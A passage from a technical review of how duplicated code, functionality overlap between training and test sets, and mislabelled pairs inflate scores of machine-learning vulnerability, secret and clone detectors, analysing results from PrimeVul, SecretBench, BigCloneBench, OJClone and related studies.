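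For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed all spaces, tabs and line breaks before computing the hashes. They also discarded functions that a commit had only reformatted, and searched for duplicates again after relabelling the data. This method still misses functions copied under a new name, which Croft and colleagues found to be a common cause of duplication. PrimeVul's 0.0% therefore means that it has no exact copies of vulnerable functions, but it may still contain near-duplicates.

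These percentages cannot be compared directly with the unique shares in Croft and colleagues' table, for three reasons:

- Croft and colleagues counted near-duplicates, and Ding and colleagues counted only exact copies.
- Croft and colleagues searched the whole dataset, vulnerable and harmless functions alike. Ding and colleagues looked only at vulnerable functions in the test set.
- Croft and colleagues required the labels to match. Ding and colleagues counted a copy whatever its label.

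The share of Devign that is duplicated depends heavily on how a duplicate is defined. It is 0.2% for identical raw samples, 0.6% by Ding and colleagues' count, 10% for near-duplicates and over 20% after slicing or tokenising. LineVul's MCC fell by 14% without the near-duplicates, so they evidently mattered even though exact copies are rare.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* counts duplicates by another unit, the vulnerable function together with its repaired version. By this count, only 0.08% of Big-Vul and 0.06% of DiverseVul are duplicates, since two entries must match in both versions. The same paper also looked for vulnerabilities shared between datasets and found a 69.8% overlap between PrimeVul and DiverseVul, from which PrimeVul is partly derived. A detector trained on DiverseVul and tested on PrimeVul may therefore be tested on many functions from its training data, even though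 neither dataset contains many duplicates itself.

Ding and colleagues did not measure how much the exact copies raised scores, but we can calculate an upper limit for recall. If q is the share of vulnerable test functions with a copy in the training set, and the detector catches all of these functions, the copies add q × (1 − recall on new functions) to recall. For a detector that catches 40% of new vulnerable functions, that would be about 11 percentage points on CVEfixes, 8 on Big-Vul, 2 on DiverseVul and less than half a point on CodeXGLUE.

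### Hard-coded secrets

A study of a related task, detecting hard-coded secrets, compares several kinds of model on the same data. These secrets are passwords or access keys that developers sometimes write directly into source code, where anyone who can read it can take them. Detectors have to distinguish real secrets from harmless strings, and many researchers train them on SecretBench, a collection of candidate secrets from GitHub.

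Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, searched SecretBench for duplicates. They represented each candidate secret by the 200 characters on each side of it, excluding the candidate itself. Of the 97,479 samples, 69.3% were exact duplicates of another sample, 8.7% were near-duplicates and 22.0% were unique. The 67,523 exact duplicates contained only 6,837 different pieces of code.

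For their experiments they used the 23,352 samples in seven programming languages, of which 59.0% were exact duplicates. They trained four models:

- a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is not a neural network
- an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text token by token
- GraphCodeBERT, a pretrained code model, with all its parameters fine-tuned
- the same GraphCodeBERT with its parameters frozen, so that only a small classifier on top of it learned from the data

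The study tested each model in three ways, using five different training/test splits for each. The first design left all duplicates in place. The second kept one copy from each group of exact duplicates, which left 10,226 samples, but near-duplicates could still appear in both the training and test sets. The third tested only on unique samples and trained on the duplicates plus the remaining unique samples.

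| Model | F1, all duplicates | F1, no exact duplicates | F1, unique test samples only | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 6 points |
| GraphCodeBERT, frozen | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 12 points |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 13 points |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 24 points |

MCC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 for the fully fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT and from 0.89 to 0.65 for the random forest. The random forest lost mostly recall, which fell from 0.86 to 0.56, while its precision fell from 0.96 to 0.85.

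Leakage may not explain the whole fall. The third design excludes all code that has a copy anywhere, which changes the kind of sample in the test set as well as the overlap. Code that many projects copy may be easier to classify than code that occurs once. The share of true secrets may differ too, which would affect F1. A cleaner experiment would keep the unique test samples fixed and vary only whether the training set contains copies of them, as Evertz and colleagues did when they leaked test data on purpose.

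### Which models depend most on copies

In the SecretBench results, removing duplicates lowered the simplest model's score the most and the fully fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT's the least. This seems to contradict Allamanis, who found that a larger network gained more from duplicates because it could memorise more. But the gain is the difference between a model's scores on copied and new samples, so a model that already does well on new samples has little left to gain. All four models scored above 0.90 with the duplicates in place, so the size of each fall mostly reflects how well the model handled unfamiliar code.

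Duplicates can therefore hide real differences between models. The gap in F1 between the best and the worst detector was 6 points with all duplicates present and 24 points on unique samples. Pretraining alone does not protect a model from losing F1 on unique samples. The two versions of GraphCodeBERT started from the same parameters, but the frozen one lost twice as much as the other.

The ranking also doesn't carry over to other data. Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, which is built on CodeBERT, a close relative of GraphCodeBERT, in the same way on each dataset. When they removed the cross-set duplicates, its MCC fell by 63 points on D2A, 4 on Devign and almost nothing on Big-Vul. This range is much wider than the difference between any two models on SecretBench, so a model that still scores well after duplicates are removed from one dataset has to be tested again on the next.

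## Why a random split of a clone dataset shares functionalities

A search for duplicates finds only repeated text, so it won't link two functions that both copy a file but have no line in common. But if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the detector has already trained on the test function's task. The three most used datasets for semantic clones, BigCloneBench, OJClone and Google Code Jam, all consist of many implementations of a short list of functionalities, so a random split puts nearly every functionality in both the training and test sets.

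### How Svajlenko and colleagues built BigCloneBench

The 25,000 Java projects behind BigCloneBench contain 24 million functions, too many for anyone to compare pair by pair. Svajlenko, Islam and colleagues, in *Towards a Big Data Curated Benchmark of Inter-Project Code Clones*, therefore searched for implementations of chosen functionalities and formed the pairs afterwards. For bubble sort, one of their first ten functionalities, they proceeded as follows:

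1. They wrote a one-line specification, "implement bubble sort for a linear data structure".
2. They collected 14 sample functions from online discussions that do this and nothing else.
3. They wrote a search pattern for a step that every bubble sort needs, the swap of two neighbouring elements. It looks for statements such as `arr[j] = arr[j+1]`, whatever the variable names.
4. They ran the search on all 24 million functions and got 551 hits.
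5. A judge read the hits, accepted 163 as bubble sorts and rejected 388.
6. They counted every pair among the 163 accepted functions and the 14 samples as a clone, which gives 177 × 176 / 2 = 15,576 true pairs.
7. They paired each sample with each rejected function, which gives 14 × 388 = 5,432 false pairs.

The judges only ever decided about single functions. Nobody checked whether the two functions in a pair were clones of each other.

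The benchmark later grew to 43 functionalities. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) gives the counts for the larger version.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalities | 10 | 43 |
| Sample functions | 42 | 101 |
| Functions the judges accepted | 6,000 | 15,290 |
| Functions the judges rejected | 53,688 | 61,756 |
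| True clone pairs | 6,164,953 | 8,915,130 |
| False clone pairs | 258,574 | 288,367 |

Published counts of true pairs vary with the release and the filters. Svajlenko and Roy, for example, excluded very short functions and very long files, and had 7,868,560 true pairs.

### OJClone and Google Code Jam

The other two datasets needed no search or judges. OJClone's 104 problems come from a teaching website that tests students' programs automatically, and all the solutions passed the tests. Pairing the 500 solutions to each problem gives 124,750 true clone pairs for each problem (500 × 499 / 2), or about 13 million in all. Pairs of solutions to different problems are the non-clones. Researchers use only a sample, usually one of 50,000 pairs, 93% of them non-clones, according to *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025).

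Google Code Jam follows the same rule but has far fewer programming problems. The version most clone researchers use has 1,669 Java solutions to 12 problems from Google's programming contest, about 139 per problem.

### Why keeping each fragment on one side doesn't help

The simplest random split assigns each pair to the training or test set by chance. The smallest functionality in the first version of BigCloneBench, unpacking a zip file, has 9 functions and 36 true pairs. If 80% of the pairs go to training, the chance that all 36 land in the test set is 0.2³⁶, or about 1 in 10²⁵.

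Splitting by pair can also put the same function in both the training and test sets. If the training set contains the pairs (A, B) and (B, C), both labelled as clones, a model can infer the label of the test pair (A, C). *AST-Enhanced or AST-Overloaded?* (2025), which compares graph representations of code, describes training, validation and test sets whose pairs came from a single pool of 8,876 code fragments.

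Many researchers use a stricter split that keeps each code fragment in only one set, which Liu and colleagues describe as the standard rule. The evaluation of the clone detector TBCCD, for instance, used 8,134 BigCloneBench functions for training and 500 each for validation and testing, and formed pairs only after this split. This prevents a model from meeting the same function twice, but the sets can still share functionalities. Even the nine functions that unpack a zip file would all be absent from the training set in only about one in two million splits.

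*MAGNET* randomly selects 1,000 Google Code Jam solutions for training and 332 for validation. The paper lists 32 for testing, but its 54,946 test pairs suggest that there were also 332. With 12 problems, that makes about 83 training solutions and 28 test solutions per problem. A similar 80:20 split of OJClone would put 400 solutions to every test problem in the training set, enough for 79,800 true pairs per problem.

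Removing this overlap requires putting all the code for each functionality in either the training set or the test set. The detectors that researchers have tested this way scored much lower.

### Recognising a task instead of comparing two functions

Overlap in functionality matters because it allows a model to take a shortcut. Suppose a dataset has ten functions for each of three functionalities: copying a file, bubble sorting and downloading a web page. For each functionality, eight functions go into the training set and two into the test set. The six test functions form 15 pairs, of which 3 are clones.

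A detector that turns each function into a vector can learn to place all file-copying functions in one region, all bubble sorts in another and all downloads in a third. It then labels two functions as clones if their vectors lie in the same region, so in effect it classifies each function separately and checks whether the categories match. If it puts all six test functions in the right category, it gets all 15 pairs right and scores an F1 of 1.

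The detector fails on other functions because it has only three categories to put them in. The last two rows below show what could happen.

| First function | Category | Second function | Category | Answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a file byte by byte | File copy | Copies a file with a library call | File copy | Clone | Clone |
| Copies a file byte by byte | File copy | Bubble sort | Bubble sort | Not a clone | Not a clone |
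| Computes xⁿ with a loop | Bubble sort | Computes xⁿ by calling itself | Download | Not a clone | Clone |
| Computes xⁿ with a loop | Bubble sort | Reverses an array | Bubble sort | Clone | Not a clone |

A detector that compared behaviour would also score 1 on the first 15 pairs, so that score doesn't show which kind of detector produced it. Liu and colleagues raised this concern about all three datasets. The concern is easiest to see in OJClone, where a model that sorts solutions perfectly by problem also detects clones perfectly.

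BigCloneBench's original labels allow an even cruder shortcut. Every false pair contains one of the sample functions, because Svajlenko and colleagues formed false pairs only between a sample and a rejected hit. By the counts in their paper, only 28,707 of the 6,164,953 true pairs in the first version contain one. A detector could therefore memorise the 42 samples and label a pair false if it contained one and true otherwise, without analysing what the other function does. It would reach 99.5% recall, 100% precision and an F1 of 0.998.

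This arithmetic doesn't show that any neural detector works this way. But a split by pair makes it possible, because the same few samples then occur in both the training and test sets. Keeping each function in only one set does help here, because the test samples are then new to the model.

### Copy File outweighs everything else

The number of true pairs in a functionality grows with the square of its number of functions, so the largest functionality supplies most of them. Copy File accounts for about half of the accepted functions in the first version of BigCloneBench and 77% of the true pairs. In the later version, it still accounts for 54% of the true pairs and 70% of the false ones, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul report. Twenty-two of the 43 functionalities together make up less than 1% of the true pairs.

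Many researchers use a balanced subset of 20,000 true and 20,000 false pairs. Kitsios and colleagues found that Copy File makes up 60% of these pairs, and the three most common functionalities together make up 90%. Only 10 of the 43 functionalities have at least ten pairs. An F1 score on this subset therefore mostly measures performance on three functionalities.

A detector can do well on such data by recognising only a few functionalities. The Copy File functionality accounts for 55% of BigCloneBench's true clone pairs that share little text. A detector that recognised only file copying would reach a recall of 55% on these pairs and, if it raised no false alarms, an F1 of 0.71.

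But the imbalance is not the main reason for the high scores. Kitsios and colleagues drew a new sample with 100 true and 100 false pairs for each of 23 functionalities. They trained and tested the detectors CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid on it, splitting it at random, as the original papers did. F1 was 94.0%, 97.8% and 92.5%, about as high as on the unbalanced data. The detectors can evidently learn to recognise the 23 functionalities when all of them occur in the training set.

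### Pairs with the wrong label

The judges accepted a function even if the target functionality was only a small part of it. One function accepted for Copy File is 762 lines long and copies a file at some point. BigCloneBench counts it as a clone of a three-line function that only copies a file.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022), in *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, warned that this construction makes the dataset a poor basis for learning code similarity. Three years later they measured the problem on 406 true pairs from the category "weak Type-3/Type-4", which contains the semantic clones and in which the two functions share less than half their text. They each judged independently whether the two functions had the same main functionality, then discussed their disagreements. They rejected 379 of the 406 pairs, or 93%. For Copy File, they accepted 10 of 211 pairs.

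The judges initially disagreed on 42 pairs, but even if all 42 were clones, 84% of the labels would still be wrong by their criterion.

The criterion is open to dispute because BigCloneBench's instructions allowed functions to perform "additional related or unrelated tasks". By that looser standard, many of the 379 pairs are labelled correctly. But few developers would want a tool to report the 762-line function as a clone of the three-line one, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found no paper using these pairs that adopted the looser standard.

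Some labels are wrong by any standard. One function accepted as an example of the Copy File functionality only stores a long text in a table. That text is the source code of another function, which includes file operations.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench as a dataset, extracting the details with GPT-4o and checking the results by hand. Of these papers, 139 relied on these doubtful labels to evaluate semantic clone detection. One of the 139 reports a precision of 99.8%, a recall of 88.3% and an F1 of 93.7% on the weak pairs. They argue that with 93.3% of the labels wrong, the true values would be 6.7%, 5.9% and 6.3%.

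Their recall figure is too low. If the detector accepts correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs equally often, it still finds 88% of the real clones. Only its precision falls sharply, which still gives a very poor F1 of about 12%.

### How wrong labels and overlap reinforce each other

Wrong labels normally lower a test score, because a model can't predict random errors. A detector that applied the strict definition perfectly would find only about 7% of the weak pairs that BigCloneBench labels as clones. Published detectors find around 90% or more, so they must have learned something that also predicts the wrong labels.

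The search terms used to build the dataset are a likely source of leakage. The search for Copy File looked for library calls such as `FileUtils.copyFile` and `IOUtils.copy`, or for the words "read" and "write" together. Functions with different purposes can contain the same calls, and they are in the dataset because of those calls. With a random split, the training and test functions for Copy File come from the same search and the same judge. A model that has learned which calls the judge tended to accept will repeat the judge's mistakes on the test set and be scored as correct. If the split kept all of Copy File out of training, the model could not have learned which calls the judge tended to accept for it.

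Some versions of the dataset make this even easier. The original labels include few false pairs, so some researchers paired functions from different functionalities to create more. CodeXGLUE's version has 1,170,339 false pairs, over four times as many as the original. The search terms alone are enough to identify many of these pairs as false, since a file-copying function and a bubble sort came from different searches. Some of the new labels are also wrong. At least 77 of the functions accepted for Copy Directory call a function named `copyFile`, so they arguably share a functionality with the functions accepted for Copy File.

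An experiment by Yu and colleagues, which Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe, supports this explanation. A simple linear model given only the names in the code did about as well on BigCloneBench's semantic clones as ASTNN, TBCCD and a third neural detector. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones, the F1 of the three detectors fell by 16% to 27%. The detectors evidently relied on names, although the experiment doesn't show how many of those names were search terms.

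The labels can also penalise a better detector. Kitsios and colleagues retrained ASTNN with a method that focuses on the similarity between functions, and the retrained model rejected 37 Copy File pairs that the older version had accepted. All 37 rejections counted as errors, but 33 of the pairs were not clones by the strict definition.

### What BigCloneBench is still good for

The benchmark's main purpose was to measure how many known clones a detection tool finds. Earlier benchmarks consisted of clones that existing tools had reported, which favoured those tools. Svajlenko and colleagues avoided this bias by using a text search and human judges to identify clones. A tool that matches tokens or syntax trees by fixed rules has no training set, so it can't benefit from overlap between training and test data.

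The results remain informative for such tools. *MAGNET* reports that the token matcher SourcererCC finds 100% of the Type 1 clones, 98% of Type 2, 61% of the strongly similar Type 3 pairs and 5% of the moderately similar ones. It finds none of the weakly similar pairs, but this counts less against the tool if most of those pairs are not clones.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept this use. They consider the benchmark valid for Types 1 to 3, which require similar text but not the same behaviour. They also say that its creators never intended it for semantic clones, which isn't quite right, because the original paper calls it "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors". Researchers who used it that way were following its creators' advice. However, the original paper doesn't propose training a detector on one part of the benchmark and testing it on another.

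### Random splits in recent papers

Kitsios and colleagues searched the last five years of ICSE, a major software engineering conference, for leading neural clone detectors and added competing ones from other top venues. They found nine, with published F1 scores between 82.0% and 97.8%. All nine papers used BigCloneBench, four also used OJClone, and one also used Google Code Jam. All nine split their data randomly, so the functionalities in the test set also appeared in the training set.

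*MAGNET*, published in October 2025, still uses an earlier detector's dataset set-up. It reports an F1 of 96.5% on BigCloneBench and 99.2% on Google Code Jam, in both cases with functionalities shared between the training and test sets. Reusing a split makes new scores comparable with older ones, but it also repeats the overlap in each new paper.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, deliberately kept the old set-ups when they tested 14 detectors on all three datasets, using each detector's original data or a split from earlier work. They explain that changing how a benchmark is built "may substantially reduce some detectors' performance". They wanted to find out whether detectors still work after someone rewrites the code, so they had reason to start from the published scores. For OJClone they used ASTNN's random split, although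 Lu and colleagues' split by problem was already available.

Other researchers have moved away from BigCloneBench, mostly because of its labels. *Launder-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for tracing rewritten code to its source, says they are least reliable for semantic clones. Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026), in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*, use two newer datasets instead. The larger, Kamino, has about 79,000 Type 4 pairs in Python. Its creators had several language models write code for the same programming tasks and then tested the results. This should give more reliable labels, but a random split of these pairs would again put solutions to the same task in both the training and test sets.

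## Clone detectors tested on functionalities they have not seen

Researchers can check whether a detector compares functions or only recognises familiar tasks by withholding every labelled pair for a functionality from training, then testing the detector on that unseen functionality. Several teams have run this test since 2021, and F1 fell sharply almost every time. The size of the drop varies widely, partly because some of the lower scores come from detectors that did no better than guessing.

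### Seven groups of programming problems

Liu and colleagues ran the most systematic test. They divided OJClone's 104 problems into seven groups by problem number, six with 15 problems and one with 14. From each group they drew 30,000 pairs for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. They trained a detector on each group and tested it on all seven, which produced 49 scores. Seven of these come from testing a detector on the same problems it was trained on, as in a random split, while the other 42 come from testing it on new problems.

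These are the F1 scores of ASTNN, a neural network that reads a function's syntax tree statement by statement:

| Trained on | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 | Test 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | **0.96** | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Group 2 | 0.32 | **0.91** | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Group 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | **0.98** | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
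| Group 4 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.54 | **0.96** | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Group 5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 | **0.98** | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Group 6 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 | **0.97** | 0.44 |
| Group 7 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 | **0.99** |

ASTNN averages an F1 of 0.96 on the diagonal and 0.42 elsewhere. The lowest score on the diagonal is 30 points above the highest score off it. TBCCD, which applies a convolutional network to the syntax tree, drops from 0.96 to 0.48. Only about one pair in 15 is a clone, so always answering yes would give an F1 of about 0.13. Both detectors score well above that on new problems, so they did learn something that carries over.

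Liu and colleagues summarise such a grid in one number, the average F1 remaining rate. Let F1(i, j) be the score after training on group i and testing on group j, and let K be the number of groups:

remaining rate = Σ F1(i, j) over all i ≠ j / [(K − 1) × Σ F1(i, i)]

For ASTNN, the 42 F1 scores off the diagonal add up to 17.76 and the seven on it to 6.76, so the rate is 17.76 / (6 × 6.76) = 0.44. TBCCD's rate is 0.50. Liu and colleagues treat a rate above 0 as a sign that a detector can generalise, but the rate means little without the F1 scores, because a detector that labels every pair a clone gets nearly the same F1 in every cell and therefore has a rate of about 1.

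The gap between scores on and off the diagonal may partly reflect whether a detector saw the test functions in training, as well as whether it saw their functionalities. As the paper describes the sampling, the training and test sets on the diagonal contain different pairs but can share functions. Each group has about 7,500 functions and 30,000 training pairs, so a typical function occurs in eight of those pairs, and nearly every function in a diagonal test also appears in training. This overlap can't explain most of the gap, because neural detectors also exceed 90% when researchers keep each function in only one set.

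If anything, two other details inflate the off-diagonal scores. Liu and colleagues took the validation pairs from the test problems, so labelled pairs for those problems helped select the best version of each model. Choi, Fuke and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Generalizability of Deep Learning-based Clone Detectors*, also object that groups from a single dataset may still contain similar functionalities.

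### More functionalities and fewer unknown words

Fifteen problems may be too few for a detector to learn what clones have in common. Liu and colleagues therefore trained on more problems, while keeping the number of training pairs at 30,000 and the share of clones at one in 15. The scores are average F1 on unseen problems.

| Problems in training | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
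| ASTNN | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| TBCCD | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

ASTNN starts at 0.44 instead of 0.42 because this experiment uses one training group for each test group rather than averaging over six. Training on a wider variety of problems clearly helps, but ASTNN makes about 80% of its gain by the time it has 45 training problems. With 89, it still scores 35 points lower on unseen problems than on familiar ones.

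Vocabulary also affects scores on unseen functionalities. ASTNN's vocabulary contains the 3,000 most frequent tokens in its training set, and it replaces every other token with the same "unknown" marker. Solutions to a new problem contain new variable and function names, so the marker hides much of the information that could help identify clones. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 40% of test functions with the fewest unknown tokens, the average share of unknown tokens fell from 13.7% to 9.4% and ASTNN's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51. Functions with common names may also be easier in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that having fewer unknown tokens caused the improvement.

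TBCCD provides better evidence. It builds each token's representation from its characters, so it can process names that were not in its training data. Without this feature, its average F1 on unseen problems dropped from 0.48 to 0.31. TBCCD's developers had found that the feature made little difference on random splits, so a researcher who tested only on those splits might have discarded it. The feature does not help every detector, however. ASTNN did not improve when Liu and colleagues added it. They also gave ASTNN an attention mechanism that matches statements in one function to statements in the other, and F1 fell from 0.42 to 0.41.

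### CodeBERT and the share of true pairs

ASTNN and TBCCD learn almost everything from the labelled pairs. CodeBERT is first pretrained on text and on code in six programming languages, so it might depend less on the functionalities in the clone dataset. In *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*, Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned it on the CodeXGLUE version of BigCloneBench, which covers about a dozen functionalities. They then tested it on two sets of pairs from the larger version, which covers 43. One set excluded every pair containing a function from the training or validation data, and the other excluded every functionality they could identify in those data.

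| Test pairs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE's own test set | 93.0% | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| New functions, some functionalities shared | 98.2% | 52.4% | 68.3% |
| New functionalities | 97.8% | 32.7% | 49.0% |

The paper reports that F1 fell by about 27% and 47%. These figures are percentage points, measured from CodeXGLUE's published score of 95.6%. The drops are 26 and 45 points when measured from the 94.4% that Sonnekalb and colleagues obtained themselves. The second drop could be an underestimate, because they recovered only about 60% of the functionalities in the training data, and some of the supposedly new ones may have been in that data too.

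The high precision does not show that CodeBERT remained reliable. About 97% of the pairs in the larger BigCloneBench are labelled as clones, so picking pairs at random would also give a precision of about 97%. Sonnekalb and colleagues don't report the share in their filtered sets, but if it is similar, the pairs CodeBERT reported as clones were barely more likely to be labelled as clones than randomly picked pairs. The fall in recall is also hard to interpret, because many pairs labelled as clones don't meet a strict definition of a clone.

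Arshad, Abid and Shamail (2022), in *CodeBERT for code clone detection*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on BigCloneBench and tested it on two other datasets, an Android dataset and SemanticCloneBench, whose creators treated two correct answers to the same Stack Overflow question as a clone pair. SemanticCloneBench has 1,000 such pairs in Java, and Arshad and colleagues added 1,000 non-clones by pairing answers to different questions.

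Heinze (2026) reports in *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection* that CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.74 on the Android data, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.64. On SemanticCloneBench, its F1 was 0.61, with a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.73. Half of the SemanticCloneBench pairs are clones, so a precision of 0.53 is hardly better than chance, and a detector that labelled every pair a clone would have an F1 of 0.67. When Heinze repeated the SemanticCloneBench test, CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.62 and a precision of 0.54.

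### Three detectors and three ways to withhold functionalities

Kitsios and colleagues tested CodeBERT, ASTNN and CodeGrid, which lays out the tokens of a function on a grid and processes it like an image. They used their balanced sample of 23 BigCloneBench functionalities in three designs:

- In the hold-one-out design, they trained on 22 functionalities and tested on the remaining one. They repeated this 23 times and averaged the scores.
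- In the second design, they trained on all 23 functionalities and tested on the 2,000 Java pairs of SemanticCloneBench.
- In the third design, they trained on SemanticCloneBench and tested on the BigCloneBench sample.

The table gives F1 in per cent, with accuracy in parentheses for the tests on unseen functionalities. All these test sets are half clones.

| Detector | Published F1, random split | F1 on the balanced sample, random split | One functionality held out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
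|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 (82.3) | 65.7 (49.8) | 63.2 (50.9) |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 97.8 | 77.3 (70.8) | 65.2 (48.7) | 42.7 (51.0) |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 92.5 | 66.7 (56.0) | 63.8 (51.0) | 49.8 (52.1) |

Kitsios and colleagues report an average drop of 31% and a maximum of 48%, though both figures are actually percentage points. The maximum is also wrong, because CodeGrid lost 48 points in the third design but ASTNN lost 51, falling from 93.8% to 42.7%.

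They measured these drops from published scores, which come from other subsets of BigCloneBench (CodeBERT's comes from a subset of 1,000), so the comparison is less controlled than Liu and colleagues' grid, where every score comes from the same sampling procedure. The random split of the balanced sample largely solves this problem for the hold-one-out design. On the same 4,600 pairs, withholding the functionality lowered F1 by 8.5 points for CodeBERT, 20.5 for ASTNN and 25.8 for CodeGrid.

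In the two designs that combine datasets, accuracy is between 48.7% and 52.1% in all six results, so none of the detectors could distinguish clones from non-clones. Labelling every pair a clone would give an F1 of 66.7%, higher than all six scores. ASTNN's F1 of 65.2% on SemanticCloneBench is therefore no better than its 42.7% in the opposite direction. The F1 is higher on SemanticCloneBench because ASTNN labelled far more pairs as clones there, with a recall of 96.2% compared with 36.5%.

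CodeBERT's results show why the hold-one-out design measures functionality overlap better than testing on another dataset does. The model had trained on neither set of tasks, yet its accuracy was 82.3% on withheld functionalities from BigCloneBench and 49.8% on SemanticCloneBench. Moving to another dataset also changes where the code comes from and what counts as a clone. BigCloneBench may also contain a shortcut that works for new functionalities, because a detector could recognise the style of the sample functions in the dataset's false pairs, whatever task they carry out, but nobody has tested this explanation.

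### Moderate F1 scores at chance level

Choi and colleagues reported MCC as well as F1, which makes it easy to see when a detector does no better than chance. They trained on BigCloneBench and tested on programming contest code from Google Code Jam and part of CodeNet, a larger collection of contest solutions. Again, half of the contest pairs were clones. CCLearner, their third detector, compares how often eight categories of token occur in the two fragments.

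| Detector | BigCloneBench, F1 / MCC | Google Code Jam, F1 / MCC | CodeNet, F1 / MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.03 | 0.66 / 0.01 |
| CodeBERT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.65 / 0.06 |
| CCLearner | 0.93 / not reported | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.36 / 0.30 |

CCLearner has by far the lowest F1 of the three on contest code but the highest MCC. It reported few clones but was right more often than chance would predict, whereas ASTNN's answers were almost unrelated to the true labels.

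Choi and colleagues also trained on contest code and tested on each type of clone in BigCloneBench. After training on Google Code Jam, ASTNN had an MCC of 0.71 on Type 1 clones and −0.01 on the pairs with the least text in common. CCLearner's MCC fell from 0.96 to 0.07. Both detectors still recognised copied code but could no longer find semantic clones. CodeBERT's MCC was about zero for every type, even for exact copies. Its F1 on BigCloneBench was still 0.61, so it was probably labelling almost every pair a clone.

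### Training on similarity instead of categories

Kitsios and colleagues tried to reduce the loss with contrastive learning, a training method that works directly on the distance between two vectors. Face recognition systems use it to compare photographs of people who were not in the training data. Let d be the distance between the vectors of two functions, y = 1 for a clone pair and y = 0 for a non-clone pair, and m a chosen margin. The detector learns to make this quantity small, averaged over all training pairs:

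loss = ½ × [y × d² + (1 − y) × max(0, m − d)²]

For a clone pair, only the first term applies, so training pulls the two vectors together. Only the second term applies to a non-clone pair, and training pushes the vectors apart until their distance reaches m. The method classifies a new pair as a clone if the cosine similarity of its vectors is at least 0.5. Kitsios and colleagues replaced each detector's final classifier with this method and left the rest unchanged.

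| Detector | Test | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | One functionality held out | 85.5% → 85.7% | 82.3% → 82.6% |
| CodeBERT | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | 65.7% → 84.1% | 49.8% → 84.8% |
| CodeBERT | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench | 63.2% → 67.6% | 50.9% → 67.1% |
| ASTNN | One functionality held out | 77.3% → 73.6% | 70.8% → 70.6% |
| ASTNN | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | 65.2% → 70.7% | 48.7% → 62.3% |
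| ASTNN | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench | 42.7% → 68.3% | 51.0% → 58.2% |
| CodeGrid | One functionality held out | 66.7% → 75.6% | 56.0% → 70.3% |
| CodeGrid | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | 63.8% → 64.4% | 51.0% → 51.3% |
| CodeGrid | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench | 49.8% → 67.2% | 52.1% → 64.0% |

F1 rises by 9 points on average, and the paper highlights the largest gain, ASTNN's 26 points. But ASTNN's accuracy rose by only 7 points in that test, while its recall went from 36.5% to 90.1%, so most of the gain came from labelling more pairs as clones. CodeBERT's 18-point gain on SemanticCloneBench is far more impressive because its accuracy rose by 35 points. CodeBERT had performed at chance level with an ordinary classifier, so its pretrained representation must have contained useful information that the classifier did not use.

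In the hold-one-out design, only CodeGrid improved significantly. Accuracy also varied widely between functionalities, which the averages do not show. With contrastive learning, CodeBERT's accuracy on shuffling an array was 95% and CodeGrid's was 52%, but CodeGrid reached 94% on computing a secure hash.

Kitsios and colleagues repeated the cross-dataset tests with OJClone in place of BigCloneBench, since few people dispute OJClone's labels. For models trained on OJClone and tested on SemanticCloneBench, contrastive learning raised CodeBERT's F1 from 27.9% to 76.1%. It lowered CodeGrid's F1 from 66.7% to 57.9%, but the original CodeGrid had labelled every pair a clone, and contrastive learning raised its accuracy from 50% to 54%. Results remained poor for models trained on SemanticCloneBench and tested on OJClone. About 6% of the OJClone pairs were clones, so labelling every pair a clone would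 give an F1 of roughly 11%, and the best detector reached 37.3%.

### Language models with examples in the prompt

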